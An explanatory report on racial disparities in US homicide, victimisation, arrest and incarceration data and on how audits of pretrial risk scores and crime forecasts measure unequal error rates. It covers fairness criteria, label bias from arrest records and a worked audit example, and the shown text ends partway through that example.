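# Racial disparities in US crime data and the auditing of risk scores and predictive policing for unequal error rates

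## Risk scores, crime forecasts and how their errors are counted

In criminal justice, a risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again or break the conditions of supervision. A crime forecast is an estimate of how likely a crime, such as a burglary or a shooting, is on a particular block over the coming days. American police departments, courts, prisons and probation offices use both, and developers build both largely from records of past crimes, arrests and convictions. Because those records differ by race, researchers and journalists have audited the tools for about a decade, comparing predictions with later records for each racial group to see whether error rates differ. They often do, and people who accept the same numbers disagree about how to interpret them.

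*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes risk assessment and prediction as the most mature and widely deployed class of AI in the justice system. The report uses "AI" broadly, to cover both tools that learn patterns from large datasets and points tables that a clerk could add up by hand.

### Scores for people

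The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful first example because its formula is public. Judges use it after an arrest when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports the courts that use the PSA, explains the scoring in *How the PSA Works*. The formula uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The points for each fact depend on the outcome being predicted. Age, for example, counts towards the score for a new arrest but not the score for missing court. The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for each of those two outcomes and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.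 *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* reports that the developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions.

Local officials agree beforehand on a grid that matches scores to release conditions, and the judge weighs the result with everything else in the case before deciding whether to release or detain the person. Two features of the design matter for any audit: race is not among the nine facts, and the second score predicts an arrest, including an arrest by citation or summons, not an offence. The arrest is the *recorded outcome*, the event that the data contain, so a person who commits a burglary and is never arrested counts as a success, and an innocent person whom the police arrest counts as a failure.

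Other officials use similar scores later in the process. Warren and colleagues list the usual inputs as prior arrests, charges and convictions, age and supervision history, with a few behavioural indicators. Prisons use the scores to place people and choose programmes for them, and probation and parole agencies use them to decide how closely to supervise people. Some judges also see them at sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, named nine states where this happened. Depending on the use, a high score may lead to a night in jail or to a place on a treatment programme that the person wanted anyway.

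Police also try to identify people who are more likely than others to commit crimes or become victims of them, a practice that the Department of Justice's 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* calls person-based predictive policing. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which the city has since abandoned, ranked people by their supposed likelihood of involvement in gun violence, as shooters or victims. Police officers act on such scores, and there may be no hearing at which to dispute them. The practice has continued since Chicago abandoned its list. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers suspected of no specific crime.

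### Forecasts for places

Place forecasts rely on the well-known tendency of crime to cluster. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson described three early products. One borrowed the idea of aftershocks from seismology, since certain property crimes seem to be followed by further offences nearby and soon after. It used the type, time and location of reported incidents and calls for service to map boxes of 500 by 500 feet where the risk of a given crime was elevated. Officers received the map and patrolled the boxes or parked a car there. Another product added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. The third identified physical features associated with crime, such as petrol stations open late at night, and suggested changes to the surroundings as well as patrols.

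The choice of records affects where a forecast predicts crime. Ferguson's first example left out arrest data, but forecasts that use it partly reflect where officers were already looking. Calls for service have a different weakness, since some people call the police more readily than others.

### How common they are

US jurisdictions routinely use individual risk scores. As of 2026, APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities, three of which adopted the tool this year. The populations it gives add up to about 94 million, more than a quarter of the country. Most of those residents will never be scored; APPR elsewhere gives the volume as hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The PSA is one of several pretrial tools. *National Tools*, an older count, found COMPAS, the commercial product examined in the best-known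 audit, in pretrial use in only 11 counties.

The best national data on the later stages are nine years old. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* gathered responses from 43 states in 2017. Around nine in ten had a statewide standard for risk tools in prisons and in parole supervision, and 78 percent had one for probation. Of the tools that states had bought rather than built, 58 percent had no local validation, meaning nobody had checked whether the scores matched outcomes in the state's own population.

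The use of place forecasting is harder to measure. According to the Department of Justice, about 90 percent of law enforcement agencies already practised some kind of "hot spots" policing by 2008, but that can mean no more than extra patrols at a bad intersection. Algorithmic forecasting is a narrower category, and its best-known American customers have pulled back. Warren and colleagues record that Los Angeles dropped its programmes. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), a law journal article, suggests that the systems have lost their appeal for many agencies while police around the world continue to buy them. Ferguson thought that many of the first programmes ended or changed, and that prediction then became an ordinary part of police software. If so, a count of products with "predictive" in the name would miss much of it. In CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools*, a University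 of Michigan survey of Michigan local governments from spring 2024, 2 percent of respondents reported that their police already used such tools, 17 percent thought it likely that they would, and 51 percent did not know. Andrea Headley, who directs a Georgetown University project that tracks justice AI in the 100 largest cities, told StateScoop early in 2026 that there is no reliable, up-to-date record of where agencies use these tools.

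### Four numbers from one table

Every audit in this field starts from a two-by-two table. In an invented example, 1,000 defendants are all scored, released and followed for two years. The court has picked a *threshold*, and anyone who scores above it is "flagged" as high risk.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| No new arrest | 160 | 480 | 640 |
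| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 360 of 1,000, or 36 percent. It describes the group's records over those two years, not any one member.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged (160 of 640, or 25 percent). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag (120 of 360, or about 33 percent). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest (240 of 400, or 60 percent).

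A fifth number, the *likelihood ratio*, combines two of these and measures how much information a flag carries. The tool flagged two thirds of the people with a new arrest and a quarter of those without, so the first group was about 2.7 times as likely to be flagged. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for this ratio. The tool classified 720 people correctly, or 72 percent, but a tool that flagged nobody would have classified 640 correctly.

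All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold as well as the score. Suppose the court raises the threshold until only 200 people are above it, 150 with a new arrest and 50 without. The positive predictive value rises to 75 percent and the false positive rate falls to about 8 percent, but the tool now misses 210 of the 360 people with a new arrest, or 58 percent. Data can't determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

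The same table works for crime forecasts if it counts map squares over a given period instead of people. A false positive is then a square that the police flagged but where no crime was reported or discovered in that period.

### Two meanings of "wrongly flagged"

At the original threshold, the tool wrongly flagged 160 people, and there are two natural ways to turn that into a rate. Of the 400 people it flagged, 160 had no new arrest, so 40 percent of the flags were wrong. Of the 640 people who had no new arrest, it flagged 160, so 25 percent of them were wrongly flagged.

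Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. A judge deciding how far to trust a flag needs a rate calculated among flagged people. A defendant who will not be rearrested would want to know the chance of being flagged anyway, which is calculated among people with no new arrest. Only the first rate can be used at the hearing, because nobody yet knows whether the defendant will be rearrested, but it is still fair to ask about the second when reviewing the system afterwards.

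In public debate, people easily switch between the two denominators. Angwin and colleagues used both within a few paragraphs. They reported that 61 percent of the people the software deemed likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years, which is a share of the people flagged. They also reported that the software falsely flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, which is a rate among people without a new charge.

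### What it would mean for a score to treat groups alike

Each of the two racial groups has its own table, and each way of comparing the tables gives a criterion of fairness. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the definitions that most later work has followed.

*Calibration* applies to the score itself, before any threshold is set. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For example, if half of the Black defendants who score 5 have a new arrest, so do half of the white defendants who score 5. *Predictive parity* holds if the positive predictive value, the share of people above the threshold who have the outcome, is the same in each group. *Error rate balance*, which computer scientists call equalised odds, holds if each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative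 rate.

Chouldechova points out that a score can be calibrated without having predictive parity. A score is calibrated if each value means the same chance of a new arrest in both groups, and it has predictive parity if the people flagged are rearrested at the same rate in both groups. Suppose that a 5 means a 50 percent chance of a new arrest and a 6 means 70 percent, in both groups, and that the court flags people with either score. If one group's flagged members divide evenly between 5 and 6, 60 percent of them will be rearrested. If three quarters of the other group's flagged members are at 5, only 55 percent will be.

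Chouldechova also defines statistical parity, under which the tool flags the same share of each group, but sets it aside as hard to justify when the task is to predict reoffending. The ongoing dispute is between predictive parity and error rate balance, because an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

### Disparity and discrimination

If an audit reports a false positive rate of 25 percent for one group and 15 percent for another, the difference is a *disparity*, a measurement that another analyst with the same data can repeat. Calling it *discrimination* adds the claim that it arose because a person or a rule treated members of one group worse because of their race. The disparity can be evidence for that claim, but the same gap could have arisen in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same tool. Members of the two groups may have committed new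 offences at different rates. They may have behaved alike while the police watched one group more closely, which would lengthen that group's prior records and add to its new arrests. The designers may have given weight to a fact that predicts well in one group and badly in the other.

A risk score can be biased even if race is not one of its inputs. The PSA omits race but counts prior convictions, and if biased policing produced some of those convictions, the score carries that bias forward without anyone in the courtroom intending it. Equal error rates would not prove a score fair either, because the records of people's histories and the records of outcomes could be wrong in the same way. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that a tool that passes a given test may still do unequal harm depending on where and how officials use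 it.

When an audit finds different error rates by race, the cause may be a difference in conduct or in policing, a fault in the tool, or unequal base rates, whose effect would remain even if the records were perfect. The 2x2 table looks the same in each case, so telling these causes apart requires evidence from outside the table about who commits offences, who suffers them and whom the police arrest.

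## What homicide, victim and arrest data show by race

Homicide is the best-measured crime in the United States because two separate systems count it. Police departments report the homicides they know of to the FBI. Doctors, coroners and medical examiners certify deaths for the states, which pass the records to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A homicide normally results in a death certificate even if no one finds the killer, whereas most other offences enter official records only if someone calls the police or an officer sees them.

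### Two counts of the same deaths

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the Justice Department's statistical agency, publishes national estimates from the police reports. Its bulletin *Homicide Victimization in the United States, 2023* (Remrey, 2025) put the number of victims at 19,800, or 5.9 per 100,000 residents. The rate for Black people was 21.3, more than six times the rate of 3.2 for white people. The rate was 6.5 for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, 4.2 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 1.4 for Asian people. More than half of the victims, 11,060, were Black. These are estimates because some police departments send in no data. The departments that did report covered 83 percent of the population, and statisticians weighted their reports to represent the rest.

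CDC's rates are higher, but the Black-to-white ratio is almost the same. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control advocacy group, republishes CDC data. Its *Black Homicide Victimization in the United States* (2026) reports 26.6 Black and 3.9 white victims per 100,000 for 2023. The Center's figures for 2024 are 22.4 and 3.5. The rates have probably fallen further since. Homicides in 35 large cities dropped 21 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to a count by the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, reported in the Dallas Express.

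The agencies' counts differ partly because they define homicide differently. CDC counted 12,276 Black victims in 2023, about 11 percent more than BJS. BJS leaves out killings that the police consider justifiable, while *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a CDC report on 2022 by Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues, includes killings in self-defence unless a law enforcement officer did the killing. The agencies also seem to use different population figures to calculate their rates. The BJS count and rate imply about 52 million Black residents, while the 13.7 percent population share that the Violence Policy Center uses comes to about 46 million. CDC also adjusts its rates for age, so a group does not have a higher rate just because it has many young adults. The Black-to-white ratio for 2023 is 6.7 in the BJS figures and 6.8 in CDC's, so these differences have little effect on the comparison.

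Homicide rates by race depend heavily on how the data classify Hispanic people. Police departments do not have to record whether a homicide victim was Hispanic, and in 2023 the entry was missing or unknown for 22 percent of victims. The Bureau of Justice Statistics therefore leaves ethnicity out of its race rates, so its Black and white categories both include Hispanic people, as do those in the Violence Policy Center's tables. Death certificates are more complete. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, found race and ethnicity unknown for only 0.4 percent of all deaths in 2025, though they caution that certificates sometimes misclassify Hispanic, Asian and American Indian people.

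Forsberg and colleagues separated Hispanic people from the other groups. Among men in 2022, they found rates of 56.0 for Black men, 11.7 for Hispanic men and 3.9 for white men, a Black-to-white ratio of about 14 to one. The Violence Policy Center, which includes Hispanic men in the other categories, reports 2024 rates of 39.0 for Black men and 5.1 for white men, a ratio of less than eight to one. Most of the difference between these ratios must come from the classification rather than the year, because the Center's ratio for both sexes together was 6.9 in 2022 and 6.4 in 2024. "More than six to one" is correct for a white category that includes most Hispanic Americans but would be too low for one that excludes them.

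### Unsolved killings and missing offenders

These rates describe victims. Comparable rates for offenders are much less certain, because nobody can record the race of an unidentified killer.

Police *clear* a homicide by arresting and charging someone and handing that person over for prosecution, or by "exceptional means" if they have identified the offender but cannot make the arrest, for instance because the offender has died. By Remrey's figures, police cleared 65 percent of homicides in 2014 and 52 percent in 2023. The rate also differed by the victim's race. Police cleared 43 percent of killings of Black people by arrest and another 3 percent by exceptional means, compared with 52 percent and 7 percent of killings of white people. That left 54 percent of Black victims' cases (roughly 6,000 deaths) and 42 percent of white victims' cases (roughly 3,300 deaths) open.

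Some of this gap may come from the circumstances of the killings. Intimate partners killed 16 percent of white victims and 9 percent of Black victims, and a killing at home often leaves an obvious suspect. Guns, which can kill from a distance, were used to kill 89 percent of Black victims and 69 percent of white victims. The bulletin does not adjust clearance rates for such differences, so its figures can't show whether detectives put less effort into Black victims' cases, witnesses were less willing to talk, or the cases were harder to solve.

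Information about offenders is missing more often when the victim is Black than when the victim is white. The relationship between victim and offender was unknown for 34 percent of Black victims and 21 percent of white victims in the BJS estimates, which already include statistical corrections for missing data. In CDC's system, which combines death certificates, coroners' reports and police reports, Forsberg and colleagues could establish the relationship in only 33 percent of homicides. A table of homicide offenders by race therefore mostly describes solved cases. If people tend to kill within their own racial group, the lower clearance rate for Black victims would make such a table understate the Black share of offenders. The lower rate would also make a person who had killed a Black victim less likely to have an arrest for it on the record that a risk score uses.

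### Victims' descriptions set against arrests

For nonfatal violence, researchers can check arrest records against what victims report. The National Crime Victimization Survey interviews people aged 12 or older in a sample of US households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported to the police. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared the survey with FBI arrest data to see how closely racial differences in arrests match differences in who commits violence.

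The 2018 survey file covered 151,055 households. Victims of rape or sexual assault, robbery or assault reported how many attackers there were, their race and whether they were Hispanic. Beck left out the 14 percent of incidents in which the victim could not give the offender's race or ethnicity. In the rest, he counted offenders instead of incidents, because arrest figures also count people. If a victim described four attackers as "mostly white", he counted three white offenders and one of another race. This choice affects the results because victims described more offenders per incident when at least one was Black (1.5 on average, against 1.2 for white offenders). About 25 percent of incidents involved at least one Black offender, but Black people made up 29 percent of offenders.

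Beck then repeated the calculation using only incidents reported to the police, the ones most likely to lead to an arrest. The comparison used about 1.18 million arrests. The FBI had tallied race and Hispanic origin separately, so Beck estimated the overlap using more detailed 2016 records from departments that covered about 31 percent of the population. In the table, "serious" violence excludes simple assault (an attack without a weapon that causes at most a minor injury), and the Black and white categories exclude Hispanic people.

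| Percent of each total, 2018 | US residents | Offenders described by victims | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All nonfatal violence** | | | | |
| Black | 12.5 | 28.9 | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| White | 60.4 | 52.2 | 48.3 | 45.9 |
| Hispanic | 18.3 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| **Serious nonfatal violence** | | | | |
| Black | 12.5 | 35.9 | 42.8 | 36.1 |
| White | 60.4 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 38.7 |
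| Hispanic | 18.3 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 21.4 |

Black people's share of arrests was far above their share of the population but close to their share of offenders as described by victims. The differences between their share of arrests and either survey figure are small enough to be sampling error. White people made up 46 percent of arrests for all nonfatal violence, significantly below their 52 percent share of offenders but not significantly below their share of offenders in incidents reported to the police. That suggests the shortfall arose partly from which incidents people reported, before the police decided whether to arrest anyone. For serious violence, neither group's share of arrests differed significantly from its share of offenders.

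Hispanic people were the exception, making up 21 percent of arrestees for serious violence but 12 percent of the offenders in serious incidents that reached the police. Some of the gap may come from measurement error. Victims could not tell whether the offender was Hispanic in 9 percent of incidents with one offender and 12 percent of those with several, and may have mistaken some Hispanic offenders for white or Black. Beck's figures do not show how much of the gap this explains, so unequal treatment by police remains possible.

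The match for Black arrestees is also imprecise. The survey estimate of 34.9 percent has a standard error of 4 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 27 to 43 percent. For serious crimes reported to the police, the interval is about 31 to 54 percent. An arrest share of 33 or 36 percent falls within both ranges, but the ranges are also consistent with a moderate bias in either direction. The data are much stronger evidence against a large bias. Even the bottom of the first range, 27 percent, is more than twice the Black share of the population, so biased arrest decisions are unlikely to account for most of the Black-white gap in arrests for violence nationally.

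Victims can be wrong about who attacked them. Beck notes that in about two thirds of incidents the victim knew at least one of the offenders or had seen them before, and cites research in which eyewitnesses were more often right than wrong about characteristics such as race. That still leaves room for error when the attacker was a stranger. The arrest data also include offences that the survey does not measure, such as stalking and intimidation. Matching racial shares in the two sources cannot show that the police arrested the right people, because wrongful arrests in one city and missed arrests in another could cancel out in a national total. The comparison excludes drug offences, which usually have no victim to interview.

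The comparison covers only one year, eight years ago. The survey continues, but Lohr (2025) cautions in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that its small sample and low response rate make it hard to draw conclusions about trends. Splitting the sample by the offender's race and by whether anyone called the police makes the estimates even less precise.

### Arrest, jail and prison rates

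In 2018, there were about 3.5 times as many arrests per Black resident as per white resident for all nonfatal violence, and about 4.5 times as many for serious violence. When calculated from victims' descriptions of offenders instead of arrests, the ratios were 2.7 for all nonfatal violence and 4.0 for serious violence.

The ratio also depends heavily on the offence. Victims described 51 percent of robbers as Black and 31 percent as white, which makes the rate per resident eight times as high for Black people as for white people. For simple assault and for rape or sexual assault, the ratio was about 1.9. A police force that made many robbery arrests and few assault arrests would show a wider racial gap in arrests than one that did the reverse, even if both treated every suspect alike.

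Incarceration figures are more recent. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reports that at midyear 2024, local jails held 566 of every 100,000 Black residents and 149 of every 100,000 white residents, a ratio of nearly four to one. Jails hold many people for short periods, so they recorded 7.9 million admissions that year but averaged 667,700 inmates.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2023* (2025) reports that 33 percent of people serving state or federal prison sentences at the end of 2023 were Black, 31 percent white and 23 percent Hispanic. Drug Policy Facts' *Imprisonment Rates In the US By Race, Gender, and Ethnicity* quotes imprisonment rates per 100,000 adults from the same BJS publication: 1,218 for Black adults, 1,045 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 606 for Hispanic adults and 231 for white adults. The rate for Black adults is about five times the rate for white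 adults.

Imprisonment rates are a poor guide to how often people offend. The number of people in prison on a given day depends on how many arrive and how long they stay, and therefore on charging decisions, plea bargains, earlier convictions and sentencing law. If two groups enter prison at the same rate but one serves sentences twice as long, its imprisonment rate will be twice as high.

### Causes, and the limits of a group average

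None of these figures explains why the rates differ. Race is correlated with many other conditions, including income. Beck cites an earlier BJS report covering 2008 to 2012, which found no statistically significant difference between Black and white people's rates of violent victimisation at any level of household poverty. If poorer people suffer more violence and a larger share of Black households are poor, poverty alone could produce a racial gap in victimisation. However, the finding covers only victims of nonfatal violence. The survey collects almost nothing about offenders beyond their demographic characteristics, so researchers can't use it to repeat the test for offenders.

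Research on gun deaths also links violence to local conditions. *Vital Signs* (Kegler, Simon and colleagues, 2022), a CDC study of gun deaths in 2019 and 2020, describes substantial inequities by poverty level as well as by race. County Health Rankings' *Firearm Fatalities* summarises work on neighbourhoods and suggests that redlining, the 1930s practice of marking certain districts as bad risks for mortgages, may have raised gun violence by restricting home ownership, entrenching poverty and segregating Black communities. This causal link is uncertain because poor neighbourhoods differ from richer ones in many ways, and correlations between places cannot easily separate the effect of a lending policy from the effects of everything that accompanied or followed it.

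Large changes over time and differences between states make it unlikely that the rates reflect something fixed about a group. In Missouri, the Violence Policy Center reports, the Black homicide victimisation rate rose from 30.7 per 100,000 in 2013 to 65.9 in 2022, then fell to 48.3 by 2024. In Wisconsin, the Black rate in 2024 was nearly 19 times the white rate, about three times the national ratio. Changes like Missouri's do not by themselves show what caused them.

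A group rate is also an average over people in very different situations. In 2024, Black men died by homicide at six times the rate of Black women, whose rate of 6.5 per 100,000 was not far above white men's 5.1. Nationally, people aged 18 to 24 were more than six times as likely to be homicide victims in 2023 as people aged 65 or older. Even a high rate can describe a rare event. At a rate of 21.3 per 100,000, about 99,979 of every 100,000 Black residents did not die by homicide that year. Close to 99 percent of Black adults were not serving a prison sentence of more than a year at the end of 2023. Someone who knows only a person's race knows very little about whether that person has been or will be involved in violence.

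### From a population rate to a tool's base rate

The ratio of more than six to one does not measure the difference in base rates that a risk score has to deal with. The ratio is based on homicide deaths, while the score predicts arrests. The denominators also differ, because the homicide rate covers everyone in the country, including infants and pensioners, and a pretrial tool scores only people whom the police have already arrested.

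In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100,000 residents. Police arrest 2,000 people from group A and 500 from group B. A court gives everyone arrested a risk score, and two years later someone checks who has been arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Arrested and scored | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
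| Base rate among people scored | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |

Per resident, group A has five times as many people with a new arrest as group B, but the tool's base rates are 50 and 40 percent, a ratio of only 1.25. The ratio per resident (5) equals the ratio of first arrests (4) times the ratio of base rates (1.25). Most of the difference between the populations is therefore in who reaches the court, which the score does not affect.

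Real base rates follow the same pattern. In Broward County, Florida, the setting of ProPublica's audit, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest within two years, a ratio of about 1.3. The gap is smaller than in the general population because the comparison includes only people who have already been arrested. Most residents of any race are not arrested in a given year. Those who are tend to be young and male and often have earlier arrests, whatever their race, so much of the difference between the two populations disappears among defendants.

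An auditor therefore has to measure the base rate among the people a tool scores, for the outcome it predicts and over the same period. Base rates differ between parolees and pretrial defendants, and between missed court dates and new arrests. Crime forecasts need a separate calculation because they cover a whole city and their unit is the map square. Their base rates depend directly on where people live and where violence is concentrated, since the comparison isn't limited to people who have already been arrested.

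Policing can also raise or lower the base rate among people scored. If officers arrest members of one group on weaker grounds, the court will score more people from that group who were unlikely to reoffend, which lowers the group's base rate. Closer policing of the same group after release raises the base rate. A gap of 12 percentage points, or no gap at all, could be the combined result of these two distortions.

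## How arrest records distort measured error rates

Audits rely on recorded outcomes, usually arrests, but many offences never lead to an arrest, and the share that does can differ between groups. This difference is a form of *label bias*, where the "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement error as inevitable and gives arrest records as an example of error that falls more heavily on one group. A model trained on such labels learns the error, and an audit that relies on the same labels will miss it.

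### From an offence to an arrest

The chance of an arrest depends on the type of offence. In 2025 police cleared 47.4 percent of the violent crimes they knew about but only 17.4 percent of property crimes, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). If two groups reoffend equally often, but one mostly steals and the other mostly commits assaults, the second group will have more arrests.

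Next, the police have to learn about the offence. Victims or others reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019, according to a victim survey estimate cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites evidence that reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. Police mostly find offences without a victim, such as drug possession, by looking for them, so the number on record depends on where officers patrol and whom they search.

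If police investigate, their success depends on whether the victim can name the offender, whether witnesses cooperate and how much time detectives spend on the case. An officer then decides whether to make an arrest. Some places require an arrest after a report of partner violence, while an officer who finds a small amount of cannabis may be free to let the person go. Police also arrest some people who committed no crime.

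Multiplying the reporting and clearance figures suggests that police solve roughly one in five violent offences. The estimate is crude, partly because the survey includes simple assault and the FBI figure does not. People who offend repeatedly give the police more chances to catch them. If each offence carries an independent 20 percent chance of arrest, someone who commits five has a 67 percent chance of at least one arrest, so a two-year audit would miss a third of these reoffenders. At 10 percent per offence, the chance is 41 percent, and the audit would miss more than half.

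### Violent crime

Many researchers regard arrests for violence as the least biased outcome for a risk score to predict, because police usually learn of violent crimes from victims. National arrest figures also match victims' descriptions of offenders, which supports that view. Fogliato and colleagues looked for differences that a national average could hide, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as either Black or white, and most Hispanic people were counted as white.

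| Percent of known incidents ending in arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

This gap is the opposite of what heavier policing of Black offenders would produce, and much of it comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders in those assaults were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

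Fogliato and colleagues consider it plausible that police departments put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Departments may also keep records differently. A department that left out incidents without an arrest would appear to solve nearly all its cases. The data contain too little information about investigations to separate these causes. Controlling for the circumstances of each incident did not give a consistent result either. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to face arrest when the victim was white, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black.

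For a risk score, where an offense occurs can matter as much as the offender's race. A simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one in Memphis. A tool trained on both cities' records would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of defendants who are more common in Memphis. It could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because few reported rapes lead to an arrest.

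### Drug offences

Drug use is the clearest example of an offence that police find by looking for it. About 24 percent of Americans aged 12 or older used an illicit drug in 2025, according to *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that runs the survey.

Very little of this use leads to an arrest. SAMHSA estimated that 69.7 million adults used an illicit drug in 2024. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) puts adult drug arrests that year at about 782,000, or one for every 89 users. Most users took cannabis, which many states have legalised, so a large number broke no state law. The estimated number of users aged 12 or older rose by about 4 percent from 2023 to 2024, while arrests for possession fell by about 7 percent, according to Filter's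 *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests*.

Surveys show a much smaller racial difference in drug use than police records show in drug arrests. *From punishment to treatment*, an article on drug law reform in New York, cites older SAMHSA drug use rates of 10.7 percent for African Americans and 9.1 percent for white people, a ratio of about 1.2. *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths* compares arrests in 43 states, grouped by whether and how their cannabis laws changed between 2008 and 2019.

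| Cannabis possession arrests per 100,000 adults | Black, 2008 | White, 2008 | Ratio | Black, 2019 | White, 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 states that legalised | 599 | 211 | 2.8 | 38 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 8 states that decriminalised | 810 | 220 | 3.7 | 361 | 103 | 3.5 |
| 26 states with no change | 819 | 203 | 4.0 | 771 | 170 | 4.5 |

The two sets of figures cover different years and drugs, and a survey depends on people admitting what they did. But Black adults would have to use cannabis at more than four times the white rate for arrests in the 26 states with no change to reflect use.

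The table also shows how much the recorded outcome depends on the law. In the states that legalised, the Black arrest rate fell by 94 percent, so a tool that predicts "any new arrest" could have a lower base rate there in 2019 than in 2008 even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Among youths in those nine states, however, Black and white arrest rates were nearly equal in both years.

The gap also varies by drug. Filter reports that in the FBI's 2024 data, Black people made up 42 percent of recorded arrests for cannabis possession but 17 percent of those in the largest category, a vaguely defined group of "other" non-narcotic drugs. These shares are approximate because the FBI's tables give totals for drug offences ranging from 822,000 to 1.8 million.

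Biased policing is one possible explanation for the racial disparity in drug arrests, and differences in how people buy drugs are another. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, a 2013 analysis, found that non-Hispanic Black people made up 13 percent of past-year cannabis users but reported 23 percent of those users' drug arrests and 24 percent of their cannabis purchases. Each purchase risks arrest, and earlier research suggested that Black buyers more often bought outdoors. *Extra-Legal Contextual Factors, Judge Demographic Characteristics, and the Sentencing of Drug Crimes* cites other work concluding that patterns of use cannot explain the overrepresentation of minorities in drug cases.

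These findings are compatible because buying drugs and using them are different acts. In the 2013 figures, arrests were roughly proportional to purchases, but arrests per user were about twice as high for Black people as for the rest of the population. Whether the records are biased therefore depends partly on which behaviour the tool is meant to predict.

### Stops and searches

Unequal search rates can create a gap in arrests even when two groups offend at the same rate. Suppose 10 percent of the people in each group carry drugs, and officers randomly search 100 people from the first group and 300 from the second. They will find drugs on about 10 people in the first group and 30 in the second. The second group will have about three times as many arrests, even though searches of both groups succeed at the same rate.

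Researchers use the success rate of searches to check whether officers search one group on weaker evidence. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The comparison can mislead because the average success rate also depends on how many people in each group look obviously suspicious.

*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson et al., 2020) compiled records of nearly 100 million traffic stops and used a statistical model designed to avoid this problem. It found evidence that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less suspicion than white drivers. Black drivers also made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark than in daylight, which suggests bias in the decision to stop, because officers have more difficulty seeing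 a driver's race at night. Legalising recreational cannabis reduced searches of all three groups, but officers still applied a lower standard when searching Black and Hispanic drivers.

### A tool that treats two groups alike

A hypothetical example shows how unequal arrest rates affect an audit. Two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders (240 people) and 30 percent of everyone else (180 people). Measured by actual reoffending, its false positive rate is 30 percent, its false negative rate is 40 percent and its positive predictive value is 57 percent (240 of 420).

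Suppose the police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and 80 percent of those in group B, whether or not the risk score flagged them, and the auditor sees only the arrests.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 320 |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 120 | 192 |
| People with no new arrest | 800 | 680 |
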